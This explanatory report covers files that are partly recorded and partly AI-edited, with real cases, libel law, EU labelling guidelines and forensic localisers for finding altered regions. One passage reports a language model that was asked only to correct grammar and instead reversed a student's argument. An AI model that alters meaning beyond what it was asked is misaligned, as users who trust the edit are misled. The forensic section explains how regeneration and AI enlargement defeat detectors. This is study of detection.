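# Files that are part recorded and part AI-made: provenance, detection and responsibility for harm

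## Recorded, edited and generated content: the terms and an example

Generative AI is software that produces pictures, sound, video or text after training on large collections of examples. People use it to make new files from a written instruction and to change existing ones, such as by removing a stranger from a holiday photograph, correcting a mispronounced word in a recording or tightening a paragraph. The changed file is then partly a record of an event or of a person's writing, and partly the output of a model. Neither "real" nor "fake" describes such a file accurately, because each word applies to only part of it.

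### Recorded, synthetic and mixed

*Recorded content* is image, sound or video that a device captured from the world, or text that a person wrote, before any AI changed it. For devices, the definition follows the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), the news industry's technical standards body. Its vocabulary for how media files are made, *Digital Source Type*, defines a digital capture as media taken from a real-life source with a digital camera or recording device. Many phones automatically merge several frames into one picture, which IPTC (2024) lists separately as "multi-frame computational capture". The merged picture still counts as recorded because every frame came from the world, even if the scene never looked exactly like it at any single instant.

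Written text fits less well under the same heading, since a person can write down a lie. It still belongs there because, like a recording, it exists before AI alters it, and a reader who has the original can compare it with the altered version.

*Synthetic content* is content that a model made from scratch. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group behind a standard for signed file histories, counts a file as synthetic if a trained model created all of it without existing media as a primary input (*Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content*, 2026). An *edit* is any change to the content of an existing file, by hand or by AI, from a crop to a new face. Most edits are unimportant, but a *material edit* changes what an audience learns from the file, however few pixels or words it touches.

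A *mixed artifact* is a single file or document that combines recorded or human-written content with parts that AI made or changed. IPTC's *New digital source type term added* introduced a near equivalent for pictures, covering composites made by AI "inpainting" (filling in an area) or "outpainting" (extending a picture beyond its frame). Its example, Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* with an AI-made room around her, is clearly not a deception. IPTC deliberately left out the word "deepfake" because its terms describe how someone made a file, not the intent behind it. "Mixed artifact" is also neutral about intent.

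### Four cases

On 22 January 2026 the US Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, in which Levy Armstrong's expression is neutral. About half an hour later the White House posted a version of the photograph with tears running down her face, which Vice President JD Vance reposted. In CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, the digital forensics expert Hany Farid called AI editing likely, though he could not tell exactly how the White House picture was made.

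The film *The Brutalist* is an example of recorded speech altered with AI. Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones recorded their own Hungarian lines. Michigan Public's *Why an acting voice coach isn't angry* (2025) recounts that, after an attempt to dub some lines with other actors, the film's Hungarian editor fed his own voice into Respeecher, a voice-conversion tool, to improve particular sounds. In The A.V. Club's *Brady Corbet says The Brutalist's AI usage was done with "utmost respect for the craft"*, the director insisted that the tool refined only certain vowels and letters and that nobody touched the English dialogue. Critics complained about craft and jobs, but few could have complained that the film misled them about a fact.

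Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) traced a TikTok video that added fake speech to footage of a real conference talk. David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health at Liverpool, had spoken at the conference about the health divide between the north and south of England. In the video, he appears to explain "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause, and recommend a probiotic. The video had more than 365,000 views by the time TikTok banned the account.

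Documents can also contain generated content. Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a 237-page report for the Australian government that cited research papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, a Sydney University academic noticed the errors when he saw a law professor credited in it with a book she had never written. The corrected version disclosed the use of a language model, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund but maintained that the findings stood.

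### The councillor's folder

The rest of this report uses an invented example, because real cases come with disputed facts. A press photographer takes a genuine picture of a town councillor holding a folder. Another person uses an AI editor to turn the folder into an envelope of banknotes. A third person posts the result, and two large accounts reshare it. Of these five parties, the poster and the two resharers may or may not know about the edit.

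The picture measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and the changed area covers 20,000 pixels, or 2% of it. The rest is accurate, which makes the false part more believable. A sceptic who checks the street, the weather and the councillor's coat will find that they are all accurate.

### How such edits come about

The person using the AI editor could have made the envelope in more than one way, and the method determines how much of the press photograph remains.

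With inpainting, the user selects an area, here the folder, and types a description of what should replace it. The selection serves as a *mask*, a map that marks each pixel as altered or not altered. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture over a series of small steps, then generates the scene again with the original as its guide. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) edited thousands of photographs this way to test forensic tools. *TGIF2* shows that the model also redraws the area outside the mask. In the paper's sample portrait of a man on skis, the teeth, sunglasses and beard all come back slightly different, although nobody asked for a change there.

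The software then produces one of two kinds of result. Many programs, including Adobe Firefly, cut the new region out of the model's output and paste it into the original picture. This is a *spliced edit*, in which only the selected region is new. Other workflows keep the model's whole output. This is a *full regeneration*, in which the model redraws the entire picture, although only one part changes in meaning. In the councillor's case, a spliced edit keeps 980,000 pixels of the press photograph (though saving the result as a compressed file may change their values slightly), while a full regeneration may keep none. Viewers would see the same envelope in both, but forensic software would do better on the spliced edit, because pasting leaves a boundary between original and generated material. Sometimes the boundary is visible. Mareen and colleagues made no spliced versions with one model,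 Stable Diffusion XL, because it discolours the whole picture and a pasted piece would stand out.

A fully regenerated picture still counts as a mixed artifact. Its pixels may all be new, but the councillor, the street and the pose come from the recording.

Many current editing tools do not require the user to select an area. The user types "replace the folder with an envelope of banknotes", and the model works out where to make the change. *LocateEdit-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard method in today's editing tools. Because nobody draws a mask, there is no map of the altered area. To build a test set of 231,000 edited pictures, Wu, Li and colleagues had to reconstruct the maps afterwards, using one model to identify the object from the instruction and another to trace its outline. The test set therefore treats the outline of the object named in the instruction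 as the "true" altered area, which may not match the pixels that changed. If the tool also redrew the councillor's fingers, the map could miss them.

Editors of this type do change things the instruction didn't mention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Where to Edit*, attribute this to the design. The model processes the instruction, the source picture and the emerging new picture as one sequence, with nothing marking any part of the new picture as off limits. It therefore has to rebuild the background along with the envelope, and it makes small mistakes in the process. In their examples, the editor Qwen-Image-Edit added a subject as asked but also made a person's face prettier. When told to remove something from another scene, it also moved an elephant. They propose estimating inside the model which region to edit and anchoring the rest to the source picture, which may narrow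 the gap between these editors and splicing.

Wu and colleagues take a more favourable view and credit recent editors with keeping backgrounds consistent. The disagreement arises partly because they used a checking model to discard edits that scored poorly on background consistency, and partly because a background can look the same even when its pixels have changed. *Banana100* (2026) reports that the commercial editor Nano Banana Pro, when asked only to copy a picture, almost always cropped it at the first step. Over repeated copies, it also added noise that no change of wording would prevent. A crop of a few pixels would put the councillor's whole picture out of line with the original, and a naive pixel-by-pixel comparison would then flag nearly everything.

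A language model's edits resemble full regeneration, because a model asked to improve a passage typically writes it out again, and the original words survive only where the model repeats them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT, with requests that ranged from general revision to grammar correction only. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the drawbacks and that America was perhaps not ready. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped the "perhaps" and kept the conclusion, which no longer followed. All three models were their makers' smaller and cheaper ones, so the strongest models of late 2026 may change less.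 Still, a writer who asks a model only to correct the grammar would have little reason to check whether the argument has changed.

### Metadata, hashes, signatures and watermarks

Arguments about where a file came from depend on four pieces of technology, which people often confuse.

*Metadata* is information stored with a file's content, such as the time, the camera model or the photographer's name. Anyone can rewrite it with free software, and a screenshot does not preserve it.

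A *hash* is a short string that a program calculates from all the bytes of a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Comparing hashes can show that the envelope picture is not the press photograph, but not whether they differ by one pixel or by 20,000.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and signs the file's hash with it, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The check doesn't show that the file's content is true, since the person who made the envelope could sign that picture too. C2PA's Content Credentials use hashes and signatures to bind a record of a file's history to its content.

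A *watermark* is a signal that software hides in the content itself, in the pixel values or the sound wave, where a detector can still find it after the metadata is gone. Google's watermark, SynthID, marks the output of the company's own AI tools.

### What "is it AI?" leaves open

Even if a perfect detector found AI-made content in the councillor's picture, three questions would remain: what the edit changed, what anyone can establish from the file's record, and who is responsible for the harm.

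The detector's answer doesn't show what changed. It would return the same "yes" if AI had only cleaned up the grain and the councillor still held a folder, and it would return "no" if a forger had painted the banknotes by hand. AI very probably had a part in all four real cases, so sorting them by whether AI was used would put the corrected Hungarian vowel in the same class as the professor selling probiotics.

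The Levy Armstrong photograph shows that it can be clear a picture was altered even when it is unclear whether AI was used. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that a SynthID check first indicated editing with Google's tools, and that a later check found the same picture authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. The tears had still clearly been added, because Noem's version without them was already public, reverse image searches placed it before the White House's, and anyone could compare the two. The councillor's picture can be checked this way only if the photographer or the newspaper kept the original and will produce it. Otherwise, a viewer has only a file with no history and perhaps a detector's score.

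As for the harm, a "yes" would apply to the file, so it would be the same for all five parties, even though their conduct differs a great deal. The photographer took an accurate picture. The person with the editor made the false part, the first poster made it public, and the two large accounts may have supplied most of its audience. People can also agree that a picture is false and disagree about what should follow. Two defence lawyers who discussed the Levy Armstrong picture with The Intercept both accepted that it was altered. Jeffrey Lichtman thought the alteration could prejudice her case and said he would try to use it as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby expected no dismissal and no meaningful sanction from a judge.

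## Which edits change what a file says

The false part of the councillor's picture takes up 2% of its pixels. It is tempting to treat a number like that as a measure of how serious an edit is, and to worry more about a file that is 60% AI-made. The case against doing so is short:

1. A file harms people through what it leads its audience to believe.
2. A tiny edit can change that belief.
3. A large edit can leave it intact.
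4. So the share of altered pixels or words is the wrong measure of whether an edit matters.

The first premise is the most open to doubt, because some files hurt their subject without fooling anyone. A fake sexual image, for example, hurts the person it shows even when every viewer knows it is fake. The argument therefore covers only files that harm by misleading people.

Deleting the word "not" from a 1,000-word witness statement changes 0.1% of its words and can reverse the testimony. Translating the statement into French replaces nearly every word, but if the translator is competent, a French reader will believe what an English reader would. Measuring edits by the share of words changed therefore ranks the translation as the larger change, even though the deletion can change the meaning far more.

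A high AI-made share is still a reason to check a file, though only that. A model that rewrites a whole essay has more chances to get something wrong than one that replaces a word, and Claude Haiku reversed a student's argument this way while correcting the grammar. The check is to compare what a viewer would conclude from the recorded version with what the same viewer would conclude from the edited one. If the conclusions differ on a point that matters to that viewer, the edit is material.

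### The altered arrest photograph

The White House's edit of the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest added tears. It also rearranged her features and darkened her skin, according to *Beware* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Defence lawyer Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that the edit made her look weak and scared, which some people might take for guilt.

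In The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026), Associated Press reporters ruled out the innocent explanation that the two pictures came from different moments and Levy Armstrong had begun to cry in between. In both pictures, the badge on the person behind her hangs in the same position, and the same lights shine through the curtain to the left of her head.

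The day after the arrest, Levy Armstrong released a video that her husband had shot. It runs more than seven minutes, from the agents' approach until they lead her to a government vehicle, and she never appears to cry. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) describes an exchange in the video with an agent who was filming her on a phone. When she asked why, the agent told her that the footage would not be on Twitter and added, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

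Officials never defended the picture as accurate. TheWrap cited the CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale, who wrote that the White House had confirmed posting a fake image. Reporters who asked for comment received a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director. He accused the people complaining of reflexively defending "perpetrators of heinous crimes" and ended with "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Jordan Kushner, one of Levy Armstrong's lawyers, told CBS News that the fictitious picture was prejudicing the potential jury pool.

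### Objections to the argument

Edits that are harmless one at a time can together change what a file says. Someone might brighten the councillor's picture, crop out a colleague, blur the sign on the building behind and smooth away a frown. Each step changes little, but by the end viewers can no longer tell where the councillor was or who else was there. The principle still works if the final file is compared with the recording, rather than each version with the one before it. In practice, though, somebody has to have kept the recording, and each person in the chain may have seen only the previous version.

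Dorr's word "memes" raises a harder objection, that meaning depends on the audience. Nobody takes a cartoon for a record of events, and if everyone had understood the crying picture as a joke, the edit would have changed no beliefs about the arrest. The administration posts plenty of cartoonlike AI images, but as Fortune (2026) observed, this picture was realistic. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* adds that it bore no watermark or other sign of alteration. An official account posted it with a caption announcing a real arrest. Many X users suspected manipulation, but the publisher had given the rest of the audience no reason to doubt the picture.

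The objection does show that whether an edit is material depends on who sees it. The envelope of banknotes could be harmless on a satirical page and material an hour later, when a large account reshares it without the page's name. The sensible test is how the edit would affect the audience the publisher could expect to reach, given what those people would know. People could still disagree about borderline cases, and I see no way to prevent that.

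An edit can also make a picture more accurate but less authentic. Suppose that motion blur in the press photograph makes the folder look like a wad of notes. An editor who was in the room and knows it was a folder uses AI to sharpen the blur into one. Viewers now believe something true about the councillor, but they also falsely believe that the camera recorded a recognisable folder. Anyone who offers the picture as proof is relying on the editor's word. The argument therefore still holds if it covers beliefs about how the file was made as well as beliefs about the scene. How the file was made hardly matters for a holiday album, but it matters a great deal when people rely on the file as evidence.

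### Altered quotations: *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*

Long before generative AI, American libel law had to choose whether to judge an altered quotation by the change in its meaning or by the proportion of words changed. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, lost his post as projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives after he turned against Freudian theory. The journalist Janet Malcolm taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him and wrote a long, unflattering article for The New Yorker, much of it in what appeared to be his own words. Masson sued over quoted passages that did not match the tapes, and six of them reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991).

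As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm published defamatory falsehoods knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Court held that deliberately altering a quotation does not amount to knowing falsehood unless it results in a material change in meaning. It rejected Masson's proposal that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar or syntax should count as false. Reporters routinely tidy what people say, and the Court could think of no way to separate tidying from other changes "except by reference to the meaning a statement conveys to a reasonable reader". It also rejected the lower court's more lenient rule, which protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said, because quotation marks indicate the speaker's words and not the writer's interpretation.

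The justices then applied the test to each passage. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying he changed his name because "it sounded better". On tape he said he "just liked" it, and the Court found the difference immaterial. It found that a jury could see a material difference in the other five passages. In one, Masson appeared to say that senior colleagues regarded him as an "intellectual gigolo", but on tape he said they thought him too junior to be seen with in public. In another, the change was mainly an omission. Malcolm's version had Masson asked to keep quiet about his dismissal because it was the honourable thing to do, and replying that his questioner "had the wrong man". She left out the rest of the offer, which was that silence would save face and might get him reinstated. Without those inducements, he seemed to be refusing to act honourably, and cropping a photograph can change its meaning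 in the same way.

The Court repeated a line from California case law that "the test of libel is not quantitative", meaning that a single sentence can be libellous even in a much longer text. The California judges had added that a milder falsehood can lose its force when surrounded by enough other material, so the accurate parts of a file may sometimes count in a publisher's favour. They would hardly do so in the councillor's case, where they make the banknotes more convincing.

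Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, disagreed with the test. White argued that a reporter who uses quotation marks claims that the person spoke those very words, so a reporter who knows otherwise has knowingly published a falsehood, whether or not the meaning changed. Under the majority's rule, White wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." His view would have protected authenticity for its own sake, separately from accuracy, and left a jury to decide whether the misquotation injured the person's reputation.

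Masson passed the materiality test but lost the case. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but decided that Malcolm had not written them with the recklessness that libel requires.

The same kind of dispute has since arisen in Levy Armstrong's own prosecution, with no AI involved. *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* (Burris) describes a November 2026 defence filing about the indictment. The indictment attributes to her the words "The time for judgment has come" and presents them as a threat. The pastor had testified to a grand jury that she said judgment begins in the House of God, which he recognised as a biblical quotation. She denies making the statement at all. But if the pastor remembers correctly, the indictment's paraphrase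 made a biblical quotation read as a threat.

### The European line between standard and substantial edits

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that make AI systems, to build machine-readable marks into AI-made or AI-altered output. The duty to show a visible label is separate. Two exceptions to the marking duty concern which edits are material. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain them in points 90 to 92.

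*Standard editing* means preparing existing content for publication without generating new content, for instance by making small changes to grammar, quality or format. Editing stops being standard when it materially changes the content's "meaning, style or intent". The other exception covers AI systems that do not *substantially alter* what the user put in. The Commission asks for a case-by-case assessment based on the same three factors and the format and type of media. This test is broader than the one in *Masson*, since a change of style alone can be enough. A hidden mark is also a much milder consequence for a publisher than a libel judgment.

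The definitions in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, which it put out for consultation in May, are almost word for word the same, but the examples differ.

| Edit made with AI | May draft | Final text, July |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar; removing dust spots or red-eye | Exempt | Exempt |
| Translating a text | Mark | Exempt |
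| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Mark | Exempt |
| Blurring or pixelating faces | Mark | Exempt |
| Deleting or obscuring a background | Mark | Exempt |
| Adding or removing objects | Mark | Mark if this changes meaning and substance |
| Summarising a text | Mark | Mark |
| Altering body shape or skin colour | Mark | Mark |

The line moved a long way in two months although the definition barely changed, which suggests that the definition does not settle many cases by itself. The final text is closer to the argument from meaning on objects. The draft would have required a mark for removing a litter bin, while the final version makes this depend on whether the removal changed anything of substance. Both versions require a mark for the banknotes.

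The Commission exempted translation and colourising as types of operation, and the argument from meaning supports these exemptions less well. A translation can reverse a sentence's meaning by dropping a "not". A model that colours an old photograph has to choose a colour for every flag, uniform and bruise, and viewers may well take its choices for fact. The general test of altered meaning could still apply to a bad case, but a provider reading the list of exempt operations would see no cause for concern. The guidelines are also non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

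There is also a gap for accumulated edits. The Commission measures a substantial alteration against the input that the deployer (the professional user) gave the system. If that input is already an edited picture, the comparison leaves out the earlier edits, so each in a series of small AI edits could fall short of a substantial alteration even if together they amount to one.

### Enhancement

The lists are least helpful with AI "enhancement", where a user asks a model to sharpen a blurred or tiny picture. Suppose a bystander's face in the councillor's picture covers 20 by 20 pixels, or 400 in all. Making it ten times larger in each direction takes 40,000 pixels. Older software fills the gaps by averaging neighbouring pixels, which gives a bigger blur. A generative model fills them with the kind of detail that faces in its training data usually have. A huge number of different sharp faces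 would shrink to the same 400 pixels, and nothing in the file indicates which of them belonged to the bystander. The face the model produces is therefore a guess, but its crisp edges give no sign of that.

After the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, the FBI released security camera pictures of a "person of interest". PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that X users asked X's chatbot, Grok, to enhance them. Grok produced a picture of a different person and turned a shirt design showing a US flag, apparently with an eagle, into a white patch of random shapes. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, posted one of the enhanced pictures as a "much clearer image of the suspect", and later added that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. When the authorities released a mugshot of the arrested man, Tyler Robinson, people on TikTok and X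 compared it with the invented face, noted the different chin and nose, and questioned whether officials had the right person. CBS News found one enhanced version in which the man looked much older than Robinson, who was 22.

Such edits can also harm the victim. In January 2026 federal immigration officers in Minneapolis shot dead Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said that Pretti had approached officers with a handgun, but videos from several angles show a phone in his hand before agents tackled him and removed a gun from his belt. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, traced a picture in which the phone had become something like a handgun. The picture carried Google's SynthID watermark, and someone probably made it by asking an AI tool to enhance a blurry video frame. It spread even though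 one officer in it has no head, and a retired US general shared it.

Critics of the shooting also used the enhanced frame. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. His spokesperson regretted the mistake and said staff had not realised that the image was "slightly edited". The edit may have changed few pixels, but it led some viewers to see a gun instead of a phone, which was the point on which the official account and the videos disagreed.

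These changes can be unintentional. Auckland police recovered a stolen Fender bass worth NZ$4,299 and thought their photograph of it was too blurry, so a staff member used an AI tool to improve it. The tool added the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and commenters mocked the police for overvaluing a cheap guitar, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026). Weston's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the sheriff in the North Carolina county stopped using AI to enhance suspect photographs after withdrawing an altered picture connected with a speedway break-in.

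Some enhancement is plainly immaterial, such as removing the grain from a portrait in which anyone could already recognise the sitter. An edit is material if it lets viewers make out a detail they could not make out before, such as a face, a logo or the object in someone's hand, because the model supplied that detail. This is true even when the added detail is correct. Judges face the same problem with enhanced video in court.

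The Commission's final text can support either marking the enhanced pictures or leaving them unmarked. Its examples of exempt edits include sharpening and "pixel filling" for "enhanced clarity", which seems to describe what was done to the image of Pretti's phone. Yet it also says that standard editing does not generate new content, and it requires a mark for substantial changes to a face. The definition of standard editing seems a better guide than the names of the exempt edits, since the harm in these cases came from the new content.

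### What a news agency allows

The Associated Press avoids most of these judgements by strictly limiting which edits its staff may make. Under its photo standards, they may not add anything to a photograph or take anything out. Photographers may crop, lighten or darken areas, convert to greyscale, and adjust tone and colour as much as clear and accurate reproduction requires. They may retouch only to remove dust on the camera sensor or scratches on scanned film and prints. They may not blur backgrounds, obscure faces or correct red-eye, all of which the European Commission now treats as exempt. Staff also may not use generative AI to add or remove elements.

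Its rules on sound and text follow the same pattern. Editors may reduce noise and adjust levels in a recording of a newsmaker if the content stays the same, and the agency's stylebook tells writers never to alter a quotation, even to fix minor grammar. The quotation rule is much closer to White's position in *Masson* than to the majority's. These strict rules prohibit many edits that would mislead nobody, while a permitted crop can still mislead by removing the person who explains the scene. But an editor on deadline can apply them without predicting what viewers will believe.

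In March 2024 a news agency withdrew a photograph of the Princess of Wales and her three children, supplied by Kensington Palace, after noticing that part of Princess Charlotte's sleeve did not line up. The misaligned sleeve misled nobody about the family, but the princess had been out of public view since surgery in January, and people were looking to the picture for evidence of how she was.

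## Finding the altered part of a picture

The news agency found the fault in the Princess of Wales's photograph by eye. Current AI editors seldom leave visible errors like a misaligned sleeve, so an investigator who suspects that the councillor's envelope is fake needs software that searches the pixel values for differences no viewer could see. A *localiser* takes one picture, normally without the original for comparison, and produces a mask that marks the altered pixels.

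### How a localiser works

Every part of a photograph straight from a camera has gone through the same sensor, processing and compression. An area that somebody pasted in has a different history, and a localiser compares parts of the picture with one another to find it.

Some of the traces used to find an altered part come from the camera. A sensor measures each point of a scene with a small random error, and most sensors record only red, green or blue at each point. The camera calculates the two missing colours from neighbouring points, which leaves regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. An envelope drawn into the picture by a diffusion model has neither these errors nor these relationships.

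Compression can also leave traces of editing. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds off the detail in each. Saving the file again rounds the already rounded values, which makes them cluster in a recognisable way. Suppose a camera saves a press photograph of a councillor in the street as a JPEG, and someone pastes in an envelope and saves the result as another JPEG. The street has then been rounded twice and the envelope once, so the clustering should appear in the street but not in the envelope.

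Pasting also leaves a seam. Adobe Firefly softens it with a gradient, but the noise and texture still change along the border in a way they would not at the edge of a real folder.

TruFor, which Fabrizio Guillaro and colleagues presented in 2023, is a neural network that combines several of these clues. It first converts the picture into a noise fingerprint, a map that mostly removes the visible scene and keeps the marks left by the camera and later processing, and then analyses this fingerprint together with the ordinary colours. *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three outputs: an anomaly map that gives every pixel a number for how far it departs from the rest of the picture, a confidence map that shows where those numbers are reliable, and an integrity score for the whole file. To get a mask, the user picks a threshold, usually 0.5, and counts every pixel above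 it as altered.

### Scoring a mask

Suppose a localiser flags 30,000 pixels in the councillor's picture, and 15,000 of them lie inside the 20,000-pixel envelope. It has flagged 15,000 pixels wrongly and missed 5,000.

*Pixel accuracy* is the share of pixels that the localiser classified correctly. The localiser made 20,000 errors in a million pixels, so its accuracy is 98%. A blank mask, which flags nothing, also makes 20,000 errors and scores 98%. For small edits, accuracy mostly measures how much of the picture is unaltered.

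*Intersection over union* (IoU) doesn't count the untouched area that the localiser correctly left unflagged. It divides the overlap between the flagged area and the envelope by the total area they cover. Here the localiser flagged 30,000 pixels, the envelope contains 20,000, and 15,000 are in both, so the IoU is 15,000 ÷ 35,000, or 0.43. *F1* is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, here 30,000 ÷ 50,000, or 0.60. It balances the share of flagged pixels that were right (a half) against the share of the envelope that the localiser found (three quarters). A mask that flags nothing scores zero on both measures.

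For any single mask, F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so F1 is never lower than IoU. A mask with an F1 of 0.60 in one paper can be as good as a mask with an IoU of 0.43 in another.

The choice of measure can change which localiser looks better. When Wu and colleagues trained and tested eight networks on their edited pictures, ObjectFormer had higher accuracy than PSCC-Net (94.2% against 91.0%) but lower IoU (60.0% against 61.9%). The best network was less than two points ahead of ObjectFormer on accuracy but 17 points ahead on IoU.

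### Spliced and regenerated edits

This method works well on a spliced edit, because the 20,000 pixels of the envelope have a different history from the 980,000 original pixels of the press photograph. If a model has regenerated the whole picture, the street, the coat and the envelope all have the same recent history, so comparing them may show no difference.

Mareen and colleagues measured the difference by editing 3,124 photographs with six inpainting models. They produced 271,788 altered pictures and kept the spliced and regenerated versions separate. Of the eight localisers they tested, only three worked adequately on spliced edits: TruFor; CAT-Net, which relies mainly on compression traces; and MMFusion, which combines several kinds of forensic signal. The table gives their average F1 scores.

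| Type of edited picture | CAT-Net | TruFor | MMFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spliced, an object edited | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Spliced, a random rectangle edited | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Regenerated, an object edited | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Regenerated, a random rectangle edited | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Spliced, an object edited, then AI enlargement | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The random rectangles test whether localisers use forensic traces. In most test sets the edited area is an object, such as a cat or a tennis racket, so a network can score well by outlining whatever object stands out. A randomly placed rectangle removes that advantage. CAT-Net did slightly better on rectangles, as expected of a tool that uses compression traces. TruFor did worse, and on pictures from one of the newer models, FLUX.1 [dev], its F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.58. Some of its success on objects therefore probably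 came from the scene rather than the noise.

Regeneration does not remove every difference. When Mareen and colleagues fine-tuned MMFusion (trained it further) on regenerated pictures from all the models, its average F1 on such pictures rose from 0.13 to 0.74. Networks that they fine-tuned on pictures from a single model did much worse on pictures from the others. Fine-tuning could also teach a network the wrong pattern. A version of TruFor that they trained only on pictures with edited objects flagged a tennis racket in one photograph instead of the rectangle of background that the editor had changed, although the change had visibly altered a sign.

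AI enlargement made the altered part almost as hard to find as regeneration did. Mareen and colleagues enlarged spliced pictures with Real-ESRGAN, a popular free AI tool, and then shrank them back to their original size. After a fourfold enlargement, CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.07. Enlargement without AI reduced it only to 0.73. A forger could easily add this step, but many people would innocently do the same to a forged picture to get a sharper copy.

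Ordinary degradation also lowers accuracy, though by less. In Wu and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression lowered the best network's IoU from 77% to 72%, and slight blurring lowered PSCC-Net's from 62% to 43%. A picture that reaches an investigator through a messaging app may have been both compressed and blurred.

### Clues from the scene

With today's instruction-based editors, the user doesn't select an area to change, so there is often no pasted patch to find. Wu and colleagues trained each network on pictures from four such editors and tested it on new pictures from the same four. The best, SegFormer, reached an average F1 of 87% and an IoU of 77%. These scores look encouraging, but they only cover editors the network was trained on.

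SegFormer is an ordinary network for dividing pictures into objects and was not designed for forensics. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding such edits requires an understanding of the scene as well as of low-level traces. However, their "true" masks are object outlines that another network drew, and a network built to outline objects has an advantage at reproducing them. This could also explain part of SegFormer's score, but not all of it, because SegFormer still has to choose the right object.

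The scores fell substantially when Wu and colleagues trained a network on one editor's pictures and tested it on another's. Pictures from an editor called BAGEL were the hardest for networks that had not trained on them. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on an older set of partly edited pictures. A TruFor network trained on edits by the model Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached an IoU of 63% on new edits by that model, but only 27% on edits by its successor SDXL and 8% on edits by Flux.1. An investigator rarely knows which editor somebody used, so the lower figures are more realistic.

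Scene clues have a further weakness, which Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) isolated with pairs of edits in *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* For each pair, they replaced the same object in a photograph twice, using the same editor and settings, once with something that fitted the scene and once with something impossible or out of place. For the councillor, the plausible edit would be the envelope of banknotes, and the anomalous one might be an envelope that passes through the fingers. The researchers kept a pair only if the two altered areas overlapped with an IoU of at least 0.5, which left 47,747 pairs from 6,500 photographs.

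Zhuang and colleagues ran nine published localisers on three collections of photographs. In 26 of the 27 comparisons, the average IoU was lower on plausible edits than on anomalous ones. The exception was CAT-Net on one collection, where it hardly found either kind (0.054 on plausible edits, 0.051 on anomalous ones). On the collection of places, the average IoU was 18% to 42% lower on plausible edits. The gap remained after they allowed for how strongly the pixels had changed and how large the altered area was, so anomalous edits are probably not easier to find merely because they are bigger.

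The low scores matter more than the gap between the two kinds of edit. No localiser averaged an IoU above 0.29 on either kind in any collection, so an investigator could not have relied on any of them, even for the impossible objects. But the gap is also a bad sign, because people who forge pictures to deceive will choose plausible edits, and the localisers are weakest on those.

### The trace an editor leaves everywhere

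Regeneration may leave a mark on the whole picture even if it destroys the differences between regions. Nguyen and colleagues studied what detectors learn from regenerated pictures, using real photographs edited by Nano Banana, Google's instruction-based editor. They took care that detectors could not identify the edits by file size, format or compression. Their main test set contains 1,950 genuine pictures and 1,950 edited ones, with 13 types of edit, such as changes to objects, text or people.

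Detection scores are given as AUC, the percentage chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen edited picture higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing scores 50.

No detector scored above 58 in the form its makers released, whether it was a forensic network, an AI model built to explain forgeries in words, or a general AI model that can analyse pictures. TruFor scored 47 and flagged a slightly larger share of the genuine pictures (17.6%) than of the edited ones (14.9%). Another network, PIM, flagged 94% of the edited pictures but also 89% of the genuine ones.

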